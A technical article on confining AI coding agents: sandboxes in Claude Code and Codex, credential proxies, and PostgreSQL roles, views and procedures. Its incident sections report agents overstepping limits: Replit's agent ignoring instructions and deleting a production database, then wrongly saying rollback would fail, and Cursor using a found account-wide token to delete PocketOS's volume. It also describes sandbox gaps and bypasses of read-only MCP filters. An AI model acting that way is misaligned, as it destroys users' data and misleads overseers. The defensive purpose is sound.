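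The difference in activation probably matters most, because good default settings protect only users who have turned the sandbox on. Without the sandbox, Claude Code still asks before its file tools go outside the working folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved Bash command can write anywhere the user can.

Codex is also stricter about Git and makes the entire `.git` folder read-only. The folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, so an agent that could edit them could make code run later outside the sandbox. The restriction also blocks an ordinary `git commit`, which therefore needs an exception. When Claude Code works in a linked worktree, which is an extra working copy of a repository, it allows commits to the shared `.git` folder and blocks changes only to the hooks and the configuration file.

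Both products allow broad reads for a practical reason. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers, runtimes and build tools need libraries and configuration files from outside the project, so restricting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary jobs. However, a command may also be able to read API keys elsewhere on the machine. For Claude Code, Anthropic names `~/.aws/credentials` and the `~/.ssh` folder, which holds login keys. Commands also inherit the environment variables of the process that started them, including any credentials, unless the user turns on a setting that removes them.

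The closed network makes broad reads more tolerable, but developers often have to open it to download packages, and even an approved site may offer a way to send data out. A developer can close some of the gap by blocking reads of the home directory and then allowing the project again:

```
"filesystem": {
  "denyRead": ["~/"],
  "allowRead": ["."]
}
```

This is Anthropic's own example for Claude Code. Codex offers something similar through named profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a profile that lets the agent read the project and the minimum set of system files, and blocks every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Such profiles need some testing, since a missing library may not show up until a build fails. Others restrict less. GitLab, for example, runs its agents in Anthropic's sandbox software and blocks reads of `~/.ssh`.

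### What the Bash sandbox does not cover

The `denyRead` setting above has a surprising exception. It stops a shell command from opening a file, but it doesn't stop Claude Code's own Read tool. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. The Bash sandbox wraps shell commands, and Anthropic lists a good deal that runs outside it:

- the built-in file and web tools, including Read, Edit, Write, WebFetch and WebSearch, which follow permission rules instead
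- local MCP servers
- hooks, which here means commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session
- plugin monitors, language servers and small helper commands, such as the one that fills in the status line

The hooks, servers and helpers run with the user's full access. Claude also uses the real desktop when it operates applications on the screen, with a permission prompt for each application.

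A developer can keep a file away from both shell commands and the Read tool by writing a permission rule that denies reading it. Claude Code enforces the rule on its own tools and also merges it into the sandbox's configuration. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, users can't override such a rule if an administrator has set it, but they can widen access that a sandbox setting has blocked.

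Codex has much the same gap. Its profiles apply to local commands, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. Turning on the sandbox therefore does not confine the whole agent in either product.

Permitted writes can also do harm outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that plants malicious code in a project's copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. Many editors run Prettier with the user's full rights whenever the user saves a file. The change might not appear in Git's list of modified files, because projects often tell Git to ignore the folder that holds installed packages. OpenAI relies on the model's training to cover cases like this, which is a much weaker guarantee than the kernel's guarantee for files outside the workspace.

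### How Codex got a sandbox on Windows

An enforced limit depends heavily on what the operating system can recognise, as Windows shows. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so users have to work inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on a Windows computer. OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex, and Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the failed attempts as well as the result. When Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or let Codex run everything unrestricted.

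OpenAI first considered three existing Windows mechanisms. AppContainer gives an application a fixed set of permissions, which works well if the developer knows in advance what the application will need. But Codex might call any shell, compiler or package manager on the machine.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It offers strong isolation, but Codex needs to work on the user's real files with the user's own tools, and the user would have to set up the separate desktop and connect it to them each time. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on Home editions of Windows.

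Mandatory Integrity Control assigns each file and process a trust level, such as low, medium or high, and prevents a process from writing to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at the low level and labelled the project folder low as well, but every other process at that level on the computer could then have written to the project too.

#### Restricting writes

OpenAI's first working prototype instead used security identifiers (SIDs). Windows identifies each user and group by a SID, and each file has a list of the SIDs that may use it. OpenAI created an extra SID called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no real user, and gave it write access to the project folder, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

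Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights. When a process has a write-restricted token, Windows checks every write twice, and both the user and at least one SID on a separate list in the token must have permission. A command therefore couldn't change a file just because the user could. The list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone.

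This gave precise control over writes and didn't require administrator rights. It could be slow to set up because Windows had to change the permissions on the project's files.

#### Advisory and enforced network limits

OpenAI found no equally good way to block the network. Windows Firewall rules generally need administrator rights, which the team wanted to avoid requiring. The prototype instead changed the environment variables that commands receive, for example:

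```
HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:9
GIT_SSH_COMMAND=cmd /c exit 1
```

Many programs send web traffic through the address in `HTTPS_PROXY`, and this value points them to a dead end on the same computer. The second line makes Git fail immediately when it tries to connect over SSH, a common protocol for remote logins. OpenAI also placed dummy versions of two SSH programs where Windows would find them before the real ones.

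These tricks stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but nothing forces a program to obey an environment variable, much as nothing forces a model to obey a safety rule in a prompt. Wiesen calls the control "advisory" because a process could open a connection itself. Even harmless software may do this, since plenty of it has its own network code.

The team then looked for a firewall rule that would affect only the commands Codex had started. Windows Firewall couldn't match the extra SID in the token. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the computer, and a rule for the user would have blocked everything the user ran. Blocking particular ports or addresses wouldn't have worked either, because the team wanted to cut off certain processes from every destination.

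OpenAI therefore accepted that setup would require administrator rights and ran the commands under separate accounts. The current design creates two local Windows users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline one. A program running under the offline account can't reach the internet even if it ignores every environment variable. The write-restricted token still controls changes to files.

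Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder, so the setup program has to grant the separate sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile folder, as well as to folders such as `C:\Program Files`. This gives them the broad read access that OpenAI's other sandboxes allow. The main Codex program also couldn't reliably start a restricted command as a different user, so a small extra program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, now starts under the sandbox account, creates the restricted token and launches the command.

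OpenAI still offers the older version as a fallback, with weaker network isolation.

### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

The sandboxes described so far use the host's own kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let a script escape. They also start with the user's existing files and then block access to some of them. Stronger forms of isolation share less with the host from the start.

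A container has its own file system, built from a prepared image, plus any folders the operator mounts, but it still uses the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, which gives a script less direct access to the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that runs inside another program and can use only the functions that program provides.

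| Form | Shared with the host | Work at start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Kernel, installed tools and most files | Apply the rules and start the command | Uses the developer's existing tools, though a few fail |
| Container | Kernel and any mounted folders | Prepare a file system from an image | Runs most Linux software, but the image must include it |
| gVisor | Kernel, with a second one in front of it | Start the second kernel as well as the container | Runs much Linux software, with some gaps and slower system calls |
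| MicroVM or full virtual machine | Hardware, through the software that runs the virtual machine | Boot a separate kernel | Runs nearly all software for its operating system |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the code | Load the code, and possibly an emulated system | Needs code compiled for it, or an emulator |
| Sandbox on another machine | Only what passes over the network | Obtain a machine and copy the files | Depends on the machine, and local tools are missing |

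Start-up time depends heavily on the image and on whether the provider keeps environments ready, so one product's start-up time is a poor guide to another's. Developers can often avoid repeating the wait. In an example from Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, the agent's container starts on first use and stays available for ten minutes after the agent becomes idle. The drawback is that files from one command remain in the container for the next.

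Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation and recommends it where a security policy requires a separate kernel. A virtual machine can also solve some compatibility problems. For example, the `docker` command doesn't work in Claude Code's Bash sandbox, and giving the sandbox access to the host's Docker service would effectively give the agent control of the host. Docker's microVM product includes a separate Docker service, so the agent can build containers without using the host's.

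OpenAI chose not to use containers or virtual machines for Codex on local computers. It argues that many developers' laptops are unique working environments that would take effort to reproduce, and that some jobs depend on tools on the host. This argument is good for laptops, but it is weak for the shop because `run_python` needs only Python, a few libraries and the file it is working on. The shop can run it in a container or microVM without exposing a home directory.

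### Running the agent outside the sandbox

Developers also have to decide whether to sandbox the whole agent or only the commands it runs. Sandboxing the whole agent restricts file tools, MCP servers and hooks as well as the shell. Anthropic says the Bash sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work. It recommends a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, which is a package that applies the Bash sandbox's restrictions to the entire process.

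But the agent's own settings and credentials are then inside the sandbox too. Codex's documentation warns that if a user runs Codex unrestricted in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials. Anthropic warns that a session in the sandbox runtime may be able to write to folders from which Claude Code loads its configuration. Unless the developer blocks those paths, the session could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox at the next launch.

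*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends every command to a separate Linux environment that can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. Willison released three prototypes that work with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's container system, and the third uses QEMU, which emulates a whole computer. All three follow the same protocols, so a user can change the kind of isolation without changing the agent.

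Cloudflare's agents work similarly. The sandbox runs in its own virtual machine and can't read the agent's storage or environment variables. Cloudflare's example also gives the model only one tool, `run_command`, so that the model doesn't use file tools that would bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

Companies can also put the two parts under different owners. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a version of its hosted agents in which it runs the loop that calls the model, while the tools run in the customer's environment, as Verdict's *Anthropic adds sandbox, MCP tunnel features to Claude platform* reports. This lets the customer keep its files and network controls in-house, but any tool result the model reads still goes to Anthropic.

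### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs access to a service that requires a secret key. The simplest method is to put the key in an environment variable or a file, but Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this the least secure option, since any code in the sandbox might leak the key. A service can instead issue short-lived keys to a workload that proves its identity, so a stolen key soon stops working. Many services don't support this method.

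Cloudflare instead adds the key after the request has left the sandbox. The agent sends a request to GitHub without a key, and a proxy on the same machine, but outside the sandbox, adds the key and forwards the request. The code in the sandbox never has the key, so it can't print the key or send it to anyone.

Several products now use versions of this idea. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox and give the agent a more limited credential. Amazon's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for Macs, gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real key. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), a network gateway swaps in the real key as a request leaves, so an agent that searches its environment variables finds only placeholders.

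In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI instead makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent begins work. This is simpler and very safe, but it doesn't work if the agent itself has to call a service that needs a key.

A proxy would help with the overeager agent that searches for other access tokens when its own fails, because the agent would find nothing useful. But a proxy doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. If the shop's proxy adds the payment provider's key to every request, a malicious script can issue refunds without learning the key. The shop should therefore either have the proxy check what each request does or leave the payment provider off the list of permitted destinations.

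Strands Box tries to combine these request checks with a process sandbox. It uses Seatbelt to ensure that commands, Python code, MCP calls and network traffic can leave only through checkpoints that apply written rules. A rule can cap spending through a payments service at $100 a day, a limit the kernel can't enforce alone. The checkpoints also share a history of events, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer's file, whether it read the file through Python or the shell.

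The design has two weaknesses. If the user gives the agent direct access to a file, reads of that file don't go through the rules or appear in the history. The checkpoints also contain a lot of complicated code. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges in the same report that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy. A plain kernel sandbox has less code to trust, although it can't enforce as much.

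### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's guidance lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones. The last column below compares them with the local defaults of Claude Code's Bash sandbox and Codex.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Claude Code's sandbox and Codex by default |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections to arbitrary sites | Mandatory | Both do this |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Both do this for shell commands, though Codex counts temporary folders as workspace |
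| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Both protect their own settings and some other files |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Neither does this |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts, under a separate user if possible | Recommended | Neither does this, though Codex runs commands under a separate user on Windows |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Neither does this |
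| Ask every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | Claude Code remembers approved domains, and Codex's rules can exempt commands |
| Supply secrets in a way that never gives them to the agent | Recommended | Neither does this locally |
| Clear out old code, data and secrets | Recommended | Neither does this, since both work in the user's own folders |

Both products nearly meet the mandatory list. The rule on configuration files applies even inside the workspace because hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

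NVIDIA is stricter than either product about approvals. It says that approving an action once and then letting it run repeatedly is not an adequate control. For example, a developer might approve a domain for one harmless download, and an injected instruction could make the agent use the same domain an hour later.

Two of the recommended controls should be mandatory for the shop. Blocking reads outside the work folder barely restricts the script when it needs almost nothing else, and it keeps the script from reading the access keys in the earlier example. Clearing the sandbox after each ticket matters because a script written for one customer could otherwise find another customer's orders.

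If `run_python` needs current orders, the shop could open a connection from the sandbox to its database. Process limits would then be of little use, because the kernel can allow or block the connection but can't filter out harmful queries sent over it.

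## Limiting what an agent can do in a database

The database itself can check those queries. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, checks whether the account that sent a query, called a role, has the privileges needed for the tables, columns and functions the query uses. If the support agent's role has no right to change orders, an update fails whether it comes from `query_orders`, a Python script or somebody who has stolen the password.

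The main reason to enforce limits in the database itself is that every route to the orders ends at the database server. A policy gateway misses any route the shop has forgotten.

The restriction also holds when the agent writes a bad query by mistake. Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues report in *AGENTNLQ* (2026) that AgentNLQ, a system of cooperating agents that turns questions into SQL, reached 78.1% accuracy on BIRD, a public benchmark for this task. It ran on GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer models probably do better, but a shop can't assume that every query will be right. If the agent leaves out the customer filter, a query on the full table returns everyone's orders, but the mistake is harmless if the agent can only see that one customer's orders.

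The drawback is that somebody has to decide which tables, rows and columns the agent needs, and update that decision when the database changes. Many companies have never done this for their ordinary software. Ozar, a database specialist, advises against a knee-jerk ban on agents' database tools and suggests reviewing the logins that applications already use, since those logins probably have too many permissions.

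### A role, a view and one customer's orders

A view is a stored query that can be read like a table and can show only chosen rows and columns. Suppose the shop keeps its real tables in a group called `shop` and puts whatever the agent may use in a separate group called `support`. The agent's access could look like this:

```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

CREATE VIEW support.my_orders WITH (security_barrier = true) AS
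  SELECT o.order_id, o.price, o.status, o.delivered_on,
         '**** ' || right(o.card_number, 4) AS card
  FROM   shop.orders o
  JOIN   shop.ticket_sessions s ON s.customer_id = o.customer_id
  WHERE  s.token = current_setting('app.ticket', true)
    AND  s.expires_at > now();

GRANT USAGE  ON SCHEMA support    TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON support.my_orders TO support_agent;
```

The new role has no rights on `shop.orders`, so any query that names that table fails. The role can read the view, which leaves out addresses and shows only the last four digits of each card number.

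The view picks the customer by means of `shop.ticket_sessions`. When a ticket arrives, the harness adds a row to this table with a random token, the customer who wrote the ticket and an expiry time. It then runs each of the model's queries inside a short transaction, which is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit:

```
BEGIN READ ONLY;
SET LOCAL app.ticket = '9f3c61d0...';                  -- from the harness
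SELECT order_id, status, card FROM support.my_orders;  -- from the model
ROLLBACK;
```

For the customer with the broken order, this returns order 48213, "delivered" and `**** 4417`. The model never supplies the customer's identity, so a ticket written in someone else's name doesn't change the result.

Putting the customer's number in the setting instead of a token would be simpler but unsafe, because any role can change a setting of this kind in its own session, so a query written by the model could switch to another customer. Filtering the query text is a poor remedy. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* describes a filter in AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL that blocked the usual statement for changing settings but missed a function that does the same thing. With a random token, the agent can still change the setting, but to switch customers it would have to guess the token of another open ticket. Alternatively,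 the shop could stop the model from writing SQL and give it a tool that runs one fixed query. The plain customer number would then be safe enough.

The word `LOCAL` makes the setting expire when the transaction ends. Without it, the setting lasts as long as the connection. Many applications share a pool of connections between users to save time, so the next customer's query could run under the previous customer's identity. In *MCP Servers for SQL*, Vivek (2026), the founder of Draxlr, which sells database dashboards, calls this the most common mistake his company sees when teams try to keep customers' data separate.

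### Row-level security and the owner of a view

The filter in `my_orders` protects only queries that go through `my_orders`. If a developer later adds a view of invoices and forgets the filter, the agent can read everyone's invoices. Row-level security attaches the filter to the table instead:

```
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY ticket_only ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_views
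  USING (customer_id IN
    (SELECT customer_id FROM shop.ticket_sessions
     WHERE token = current_setting('app.ticket', true)
       AND expires_at > now()));
```

PostgreSQL now adds this condition to every query in which the role `support_views` reads the table. A role that has permission to read the table but no policy of its own gets no rows, so forgetting a policy causes missing data rather than a leak.

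The policy names `support_views` and not `support_agent` because, by default, a PostgreSQL view reads the underlying tables under its owner's privileges and row policies. The agent can therefore read `my_orders` without any rights on the orders table.

A view can also easily undo the protection of a row policy. Developers often create tables and views under the same account, and PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from its row policies. A view owned by that account ignores the policy and shows every row, unless the view has its own filter. Superusers and roles with a special right to bypass row security are always exempt. The agent in the Supabase leak connected through such a role, as Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

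Since version 15, PostgreSQL has had a setting called `security_invoker`, which makes a view use the privileges of whoever queries it. This setting conflicts with masking. For a view to show the last four digits of a card number, the agent's role would need permission to read the full number. The agent could then skip the view and read the full number from the table.

| How the shop sets up the view | Do row policies apply? | Can it hide card numbers? |
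|---|---|---|
| Default setting, owned by the tables' owner | No, unless the shop also forces them on the owner | Yes |
| Default setting, owned by `support_views`, which can read the tables but doesn't own them | Yes, those for `support_views` | Yes |
| `security_invoker` | Yes, those for the agent's role | No, because the agent needs access to the column |

The second arrangement suits the shop best. The agent logs in as `support_agent`, and nobody logs in as `support_views`, which exists only to own views.

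Without the `security_barrier` setting in the first example, PostgreSQL may save time by testing a condition from the agent's query before applying the view's own filter. A function in that condition, or an error message it triggers, could then reveal something about another customer's row. With the setting on, PostgreSQL applies the view's filter first, unless the condition uses only functions known not to leak data this way. This makes some queries slower.

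### One query through a database proxy

A shop can also put a database proxy, which is a policy gateway for SQL, between the agent and the database. An open-source example is postgres-mcp, an MCP server that carries out many of the usual steps, according to its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *pgmcp* (2026). Suppose a customer asks which card paid for the order that arrived in October, and the model writes a query on `support.my_orders`. A careful proxy would handle it like this:

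1. The proxy checks the harness's credential and looks up the ticket, which determines the customer. The shop would have to add this step to postgres-mcp, which has no authentication and is meant only for local or internal networks.
2. It parses the query, turning the text into a tree that shows each statement, table and function. For this postgres-mcp uses PostgreSQL's own parser, so the proxy and the database are unlikely to disagree about what a query means.
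3. It refuses anything except a single SELECT on the permitted view, using functions from a short list. The rules in postgres-mcp work the other way round and block 23 kinds of operation by default, such as dropping a table or deleting rows without a condition.
4. It connects as `support_agent` to a replica, which is a copy of the database that continually receives changes from the main server and accepts only reads. It sets the ticket's token, runs the query and cancels it if it takes longer than a few seconds.
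5. It masks anything sensitive that remains in the result.
6. It cuts the result off at a fixed size, returns it to the harness and logs the query, the time it took and the number of rows.

A slow query on a replica delays the replica's other readers but not customers who are placing orders. The replica can be slightly out of date, so the shop should check the main server before it pays a refund. The ticket's token also has to reach the replica before the first query can work.

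Masking in the proxy is weaker than masking in the view. The proxy looks for patterns, such as 16 digits in a row, and would miss a card number stored with spaces. If the view removes the digits, the full number never leaves the database.

A proxy may not apply its protections to every tool. In postgres-mcp, the tools that list tables and describe their columns skip the rules and the masking. This gap is fairly small because these tools return the database's structure and not its rows, but an organization should look for such gaps before it relies on a proxy.

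postgres-mcp can add advice to error messages. After "permission denied", for example, it can suggest a view that the agent is allowed to read. This might well make an overeager agent less likely to look for another password.

The layers stop different things:

| Harm | What stops it | What helps but can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An update to an order | A role without the right to update, or a replica | Rules in the proxy, read-only transactions |
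| A read of another customer's orders | The view's filter or a row policy | A proxy rule that looks for the customer's number in the query |
| A function with side effects | A role without the right to run the function | A list of permitted functions in the proxy |
| An exhausting query | A time limit that the proxy enforces | A limit on rows, since a query can scan millions of rows and return one |
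| Disclosure of data the agent may read | Nothing in the database | Masking and narrower views, which leave less to disclose |

The third row needs care because PostgreSQL lets every role run newly created functions unless someone withdraws that right. If the shop has a function that cancels an order and runs with its author's privileges, an agent with no right to update anything may still be able to cancel orders by calling it from a SELECT. A session can also change PostgreSQL's time limit, so the proxy should enforce its own.

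No database setting can help with the last row, because the agent has to read a customer's order to answer a question about it. Only limits on the tools that send data can stop the agent from passing the details on.

### Why a read-only mode can fail

Many MCP servers for databases offer a read-only mode, and developers often use it instead of creating a restricted role. This mode usually filters the query's text, runs the query in a read-only transaction, or does both. A filter can miss a disguised query. A read-only transaction is stronger because the database enforces it, but commands in the session can end it. A restricted role avoids this problem because it can't give itself a privilege that it has no right to grant.

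Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how a read-only transaction can fail. Anthropic had published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL as a model for other developers. The server started a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then rolled the transaction back. This blocked an attempt to delete every table when it was sent on its own. But the server accepted several statements in one string. If one of them ended the transaction early, the statements after it ran with the full rights of the database role. An attacker only had to get a chatbot to pass on such a string.

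The first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw, and a security researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog's engineers found it independently and sent a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries fixed its own version the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the server, but didn't publish a corrected package. In August, developers were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

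Datadog Security Labs recommends a restricted role in any case, since it would have prevented the deletion even outside the transaction. But a malicious query could still change a session's settings under a restricted role, and because the server reused connections, the change could affect whoever used the connection next. For example, an attacker could make other people's queries fail by setting the time limit to one millisecond. The patch therefore allows only one statement per query and discards the connection afterwards.

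In 2026, penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL MCP servers, including MariaDB's official one, according to Vivek. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden statements. Others let a second statement through or pasted a tool's arguments directly into the SQL. In at least one case, he combined flaws to run code on the machine hosting a PostgreSQL database. The details need some caution because this account is secondhand, comes from a company that sells an alternative, and dates Datadog's study to April 2026 instead of August 2025.

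The general pattern is well supported, though, because several public vulnerability records describe similar failures:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) covers ProxySQL, a database proxy. Its read-only tool for agents looked for forbidden words and checked the first keyword, but could still run several statements, including ones that changed data.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* concerns a server that only checked whether the query began with SELECT.
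- AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) concerns the company's MCP server for MySQL, where comments inside a statement could hide it from the check.

Akamai also found flaws in three database MCP servers in 2026, and one of these servers checked only the first word of a query. AWS calls its server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says that the effective boundary is the database user's permissions.

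Postgres MCP Pro offered a "restricted mode" that was supposed to make a separate read-only role unnecessary, but researchers found a way around it in 2026. The project had not yet released a fix when Forkast reported this. Developers who relied on that mode and connected as the database's owner had no other safeguard.

Filters are still useful as an outer layer because they can catch resource-heavy queries and return a clear explanation. But the agent should still be unable to change an order when a shop switches its filter off. The shop can test this by logging in as the agent's role and attempting a harmless update, which the database should refuse. The same test will reveal whether the role has inherited extra update rights from another role, which is easy to miss in a list of grants.

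### Letting an agent write

The support agent has to issue refunds, so a read-only role isn't enough. The shop could grant it the right to update orders, but that would also let it change prices. A stored procedure is a safer option. It is a small program that lives in the database and makes one kind of change. PostgreSQL would usually call this one a function:

```
CREATE FUNCTION support.record_refund(p_order int, p_amount numeric)
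RETURNS boolean
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
  UPDATE shop.orders o
  SET    refunded = o.refunded + p_amount
  FROM   shop.ticket_sessions s
  WHERE  o.order_id = p_order
    AND  s.customer_id = o.customer_id
    AND  s.token = current_setting('app.ticket', true)
    AND  s.expires_at > now()
    AND  p_amount > 0
    AND  o.refunded + p_amount <= least(o.price, 100)
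  RETURNING true;
$$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION support.record_refund FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT  EXECUTE ON FUNCTION support.record_refund TO support_agent;
```

`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's privileges, so the agent can record a refund without permission to update the table. The function accepts only orders that belong to the customer who wrote the ticket, and it caps total refunds on each order at the order's price or $100, whichever is lower. The check and the update happen in a single statement, so two simultaneous calls can't both pass based on the old total. The `search_path` line stops a caller from substituting its own version of a database object the function uses.

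A separate payment program can then pay whatever the table records. This enforces the same rule as the policy gateway, but it also applies to a Python script that connects to the database directly. Like the gateway, it cannot check whether the item really arrived broken.

Microsoft (2026) offers a general version of this approach for SQL Server and other databases. Its SQL MCP Server gives agents access only to the tables, views and stored procedures that a developer lists, and can hide particular fields from particular roles. The developer's rules determine how narrow that access is, and Microsoft's simplified example gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers.

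Procedures work well for changes the shop can foresee. For one-off jobs, such as correcting a courier's name on hundreds of orders, the shop can preview the change. The harness starts a transaction, runs the agent's update and counts the affected rows. A program or a person can then compare that count with the number they expected before the change becomes permanent. If the update should have changed 300 orders but changed 48,000, the harness cancels the transaction and the table stays as it was. postgres-mcp can do this automatically with hooks, which are checks that run after a query but before the change becomes permanent.

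A preview has to be quick, because an open transaction can lock the affected rows and hold up other work. The harness can cancel the transaction and run the update again after a person approves it, but the data may have changed by then. A person also can't tell from a row count whether the agent changed the right 300 orders. And if the update caused a program to send emails, cancelling the transaction won't unsend them.

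For larger changes, an agent can work on a copy. Copying a big database is slow and expensive, so some database services offer copy-on-write branches. A new branch shares all its data with the original. When the agent changes something on the branch, the service stores the changed block separately and leaves the original alone. The agent can therefore test a change on realistic data within seconds, and the developer can delete the branch if the change goes wrong.

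A branch contains the same private data as the original database, so the agent's role needs the same restrictions there. Applying a tested change to the live database is also harder than making the branch. Customers keep placing orders during the test, so the developer usually can't replace the live database with the branch and has to run the change again on the live data.

### The Replit deletion

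The simplest separation is to give an agent a development database with invented or disposable data and no access to the live (production) database. A deletion in July 2025 at Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts applications, is a strong argument for this separation.

Replit's agent deleted a production database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using the agent to build an application. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (AI Incident Database, 2025), which reproduces a report by The Register, says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and ran destructive commands after some queries came back empty.

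No control backed up those warnings by blocking commands, but SaaStr considers the biggest fault to be that the agent had direct access to production data while it was developing the application. Lemkin's team had not realised that the preview and the live application used the same database. If the preview had used a separate database, the same commands would have destroyed test data instead.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he restored the data manually (Fortune, 2025). An agent's account of the damage is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do next.

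Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to The Stack, Masad said the separation would "categorically" prevent such deletions.

Replit's documentation now states that the agent can edit the development database, and that users must turn on editing by hand to change production data. But when the user publishes the application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production. If the agent has deleted a column in development, publishing can delete it from the live database too, so the user still needs to review the changes before publishing.

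Publishing also doesn't copy grants, so a developer who restricts the agent's role in development has to repeat the work in production. If the developer forgets, the restricted role should fail to read anything, which is inconvenient but safe. The danger is that the developer then gets the application working again by connecting as the owner.

### Deletions through the hosting provider

A 2026 case shows a limit to database permissions. On 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car.

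The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete the storage volume that held the database. No role, view or row policy could have prevented this, because they govern only what happens inside the database, and the agent never sent it a query.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but the token the agent used covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its dashboard, but deleted them immediately when the request came through its API. The agent's request also made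 the backups appear to be gone.

Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes, as Tom's Hardware also reported. But PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

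*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a similar accident that had happened in February. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file.

Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began to create duplicates of existing infrastructure. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file, which listed the real infrastructure of his course platform, and the agent replaced the current file with it. The agent then ran the command that deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev allowed this because he thought the command would remove only the duplicates, but it deleted a database with two and a half years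 of students' work.

Claude had earlier advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but the shared infrastructure put the course data at risk.

Newer models still make such mistakes. According to Antipov's (2026) Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it in July 2026. Separate databases protect production data only if the agent has no credential for the production database, because an agent with credentials for both can always pick the wrong one.

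### Backups and the limits of undo

Grigorev had daily backups, but AWS deleted them along with the database because the request covered both. He paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. Restoring the data, which included a table of 1,943,200 rows, took 24 hours.

He has since put some backups where Terraform can't reach them and turned on a protection that has to be removed before anyone can delete the database. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Every night, a program tests the latest backup by restoring it as a new database and running a simple query, then stops the new database to save money. This is a much better test than looking at a list of backups, which doesn't show whether any of them will restore.

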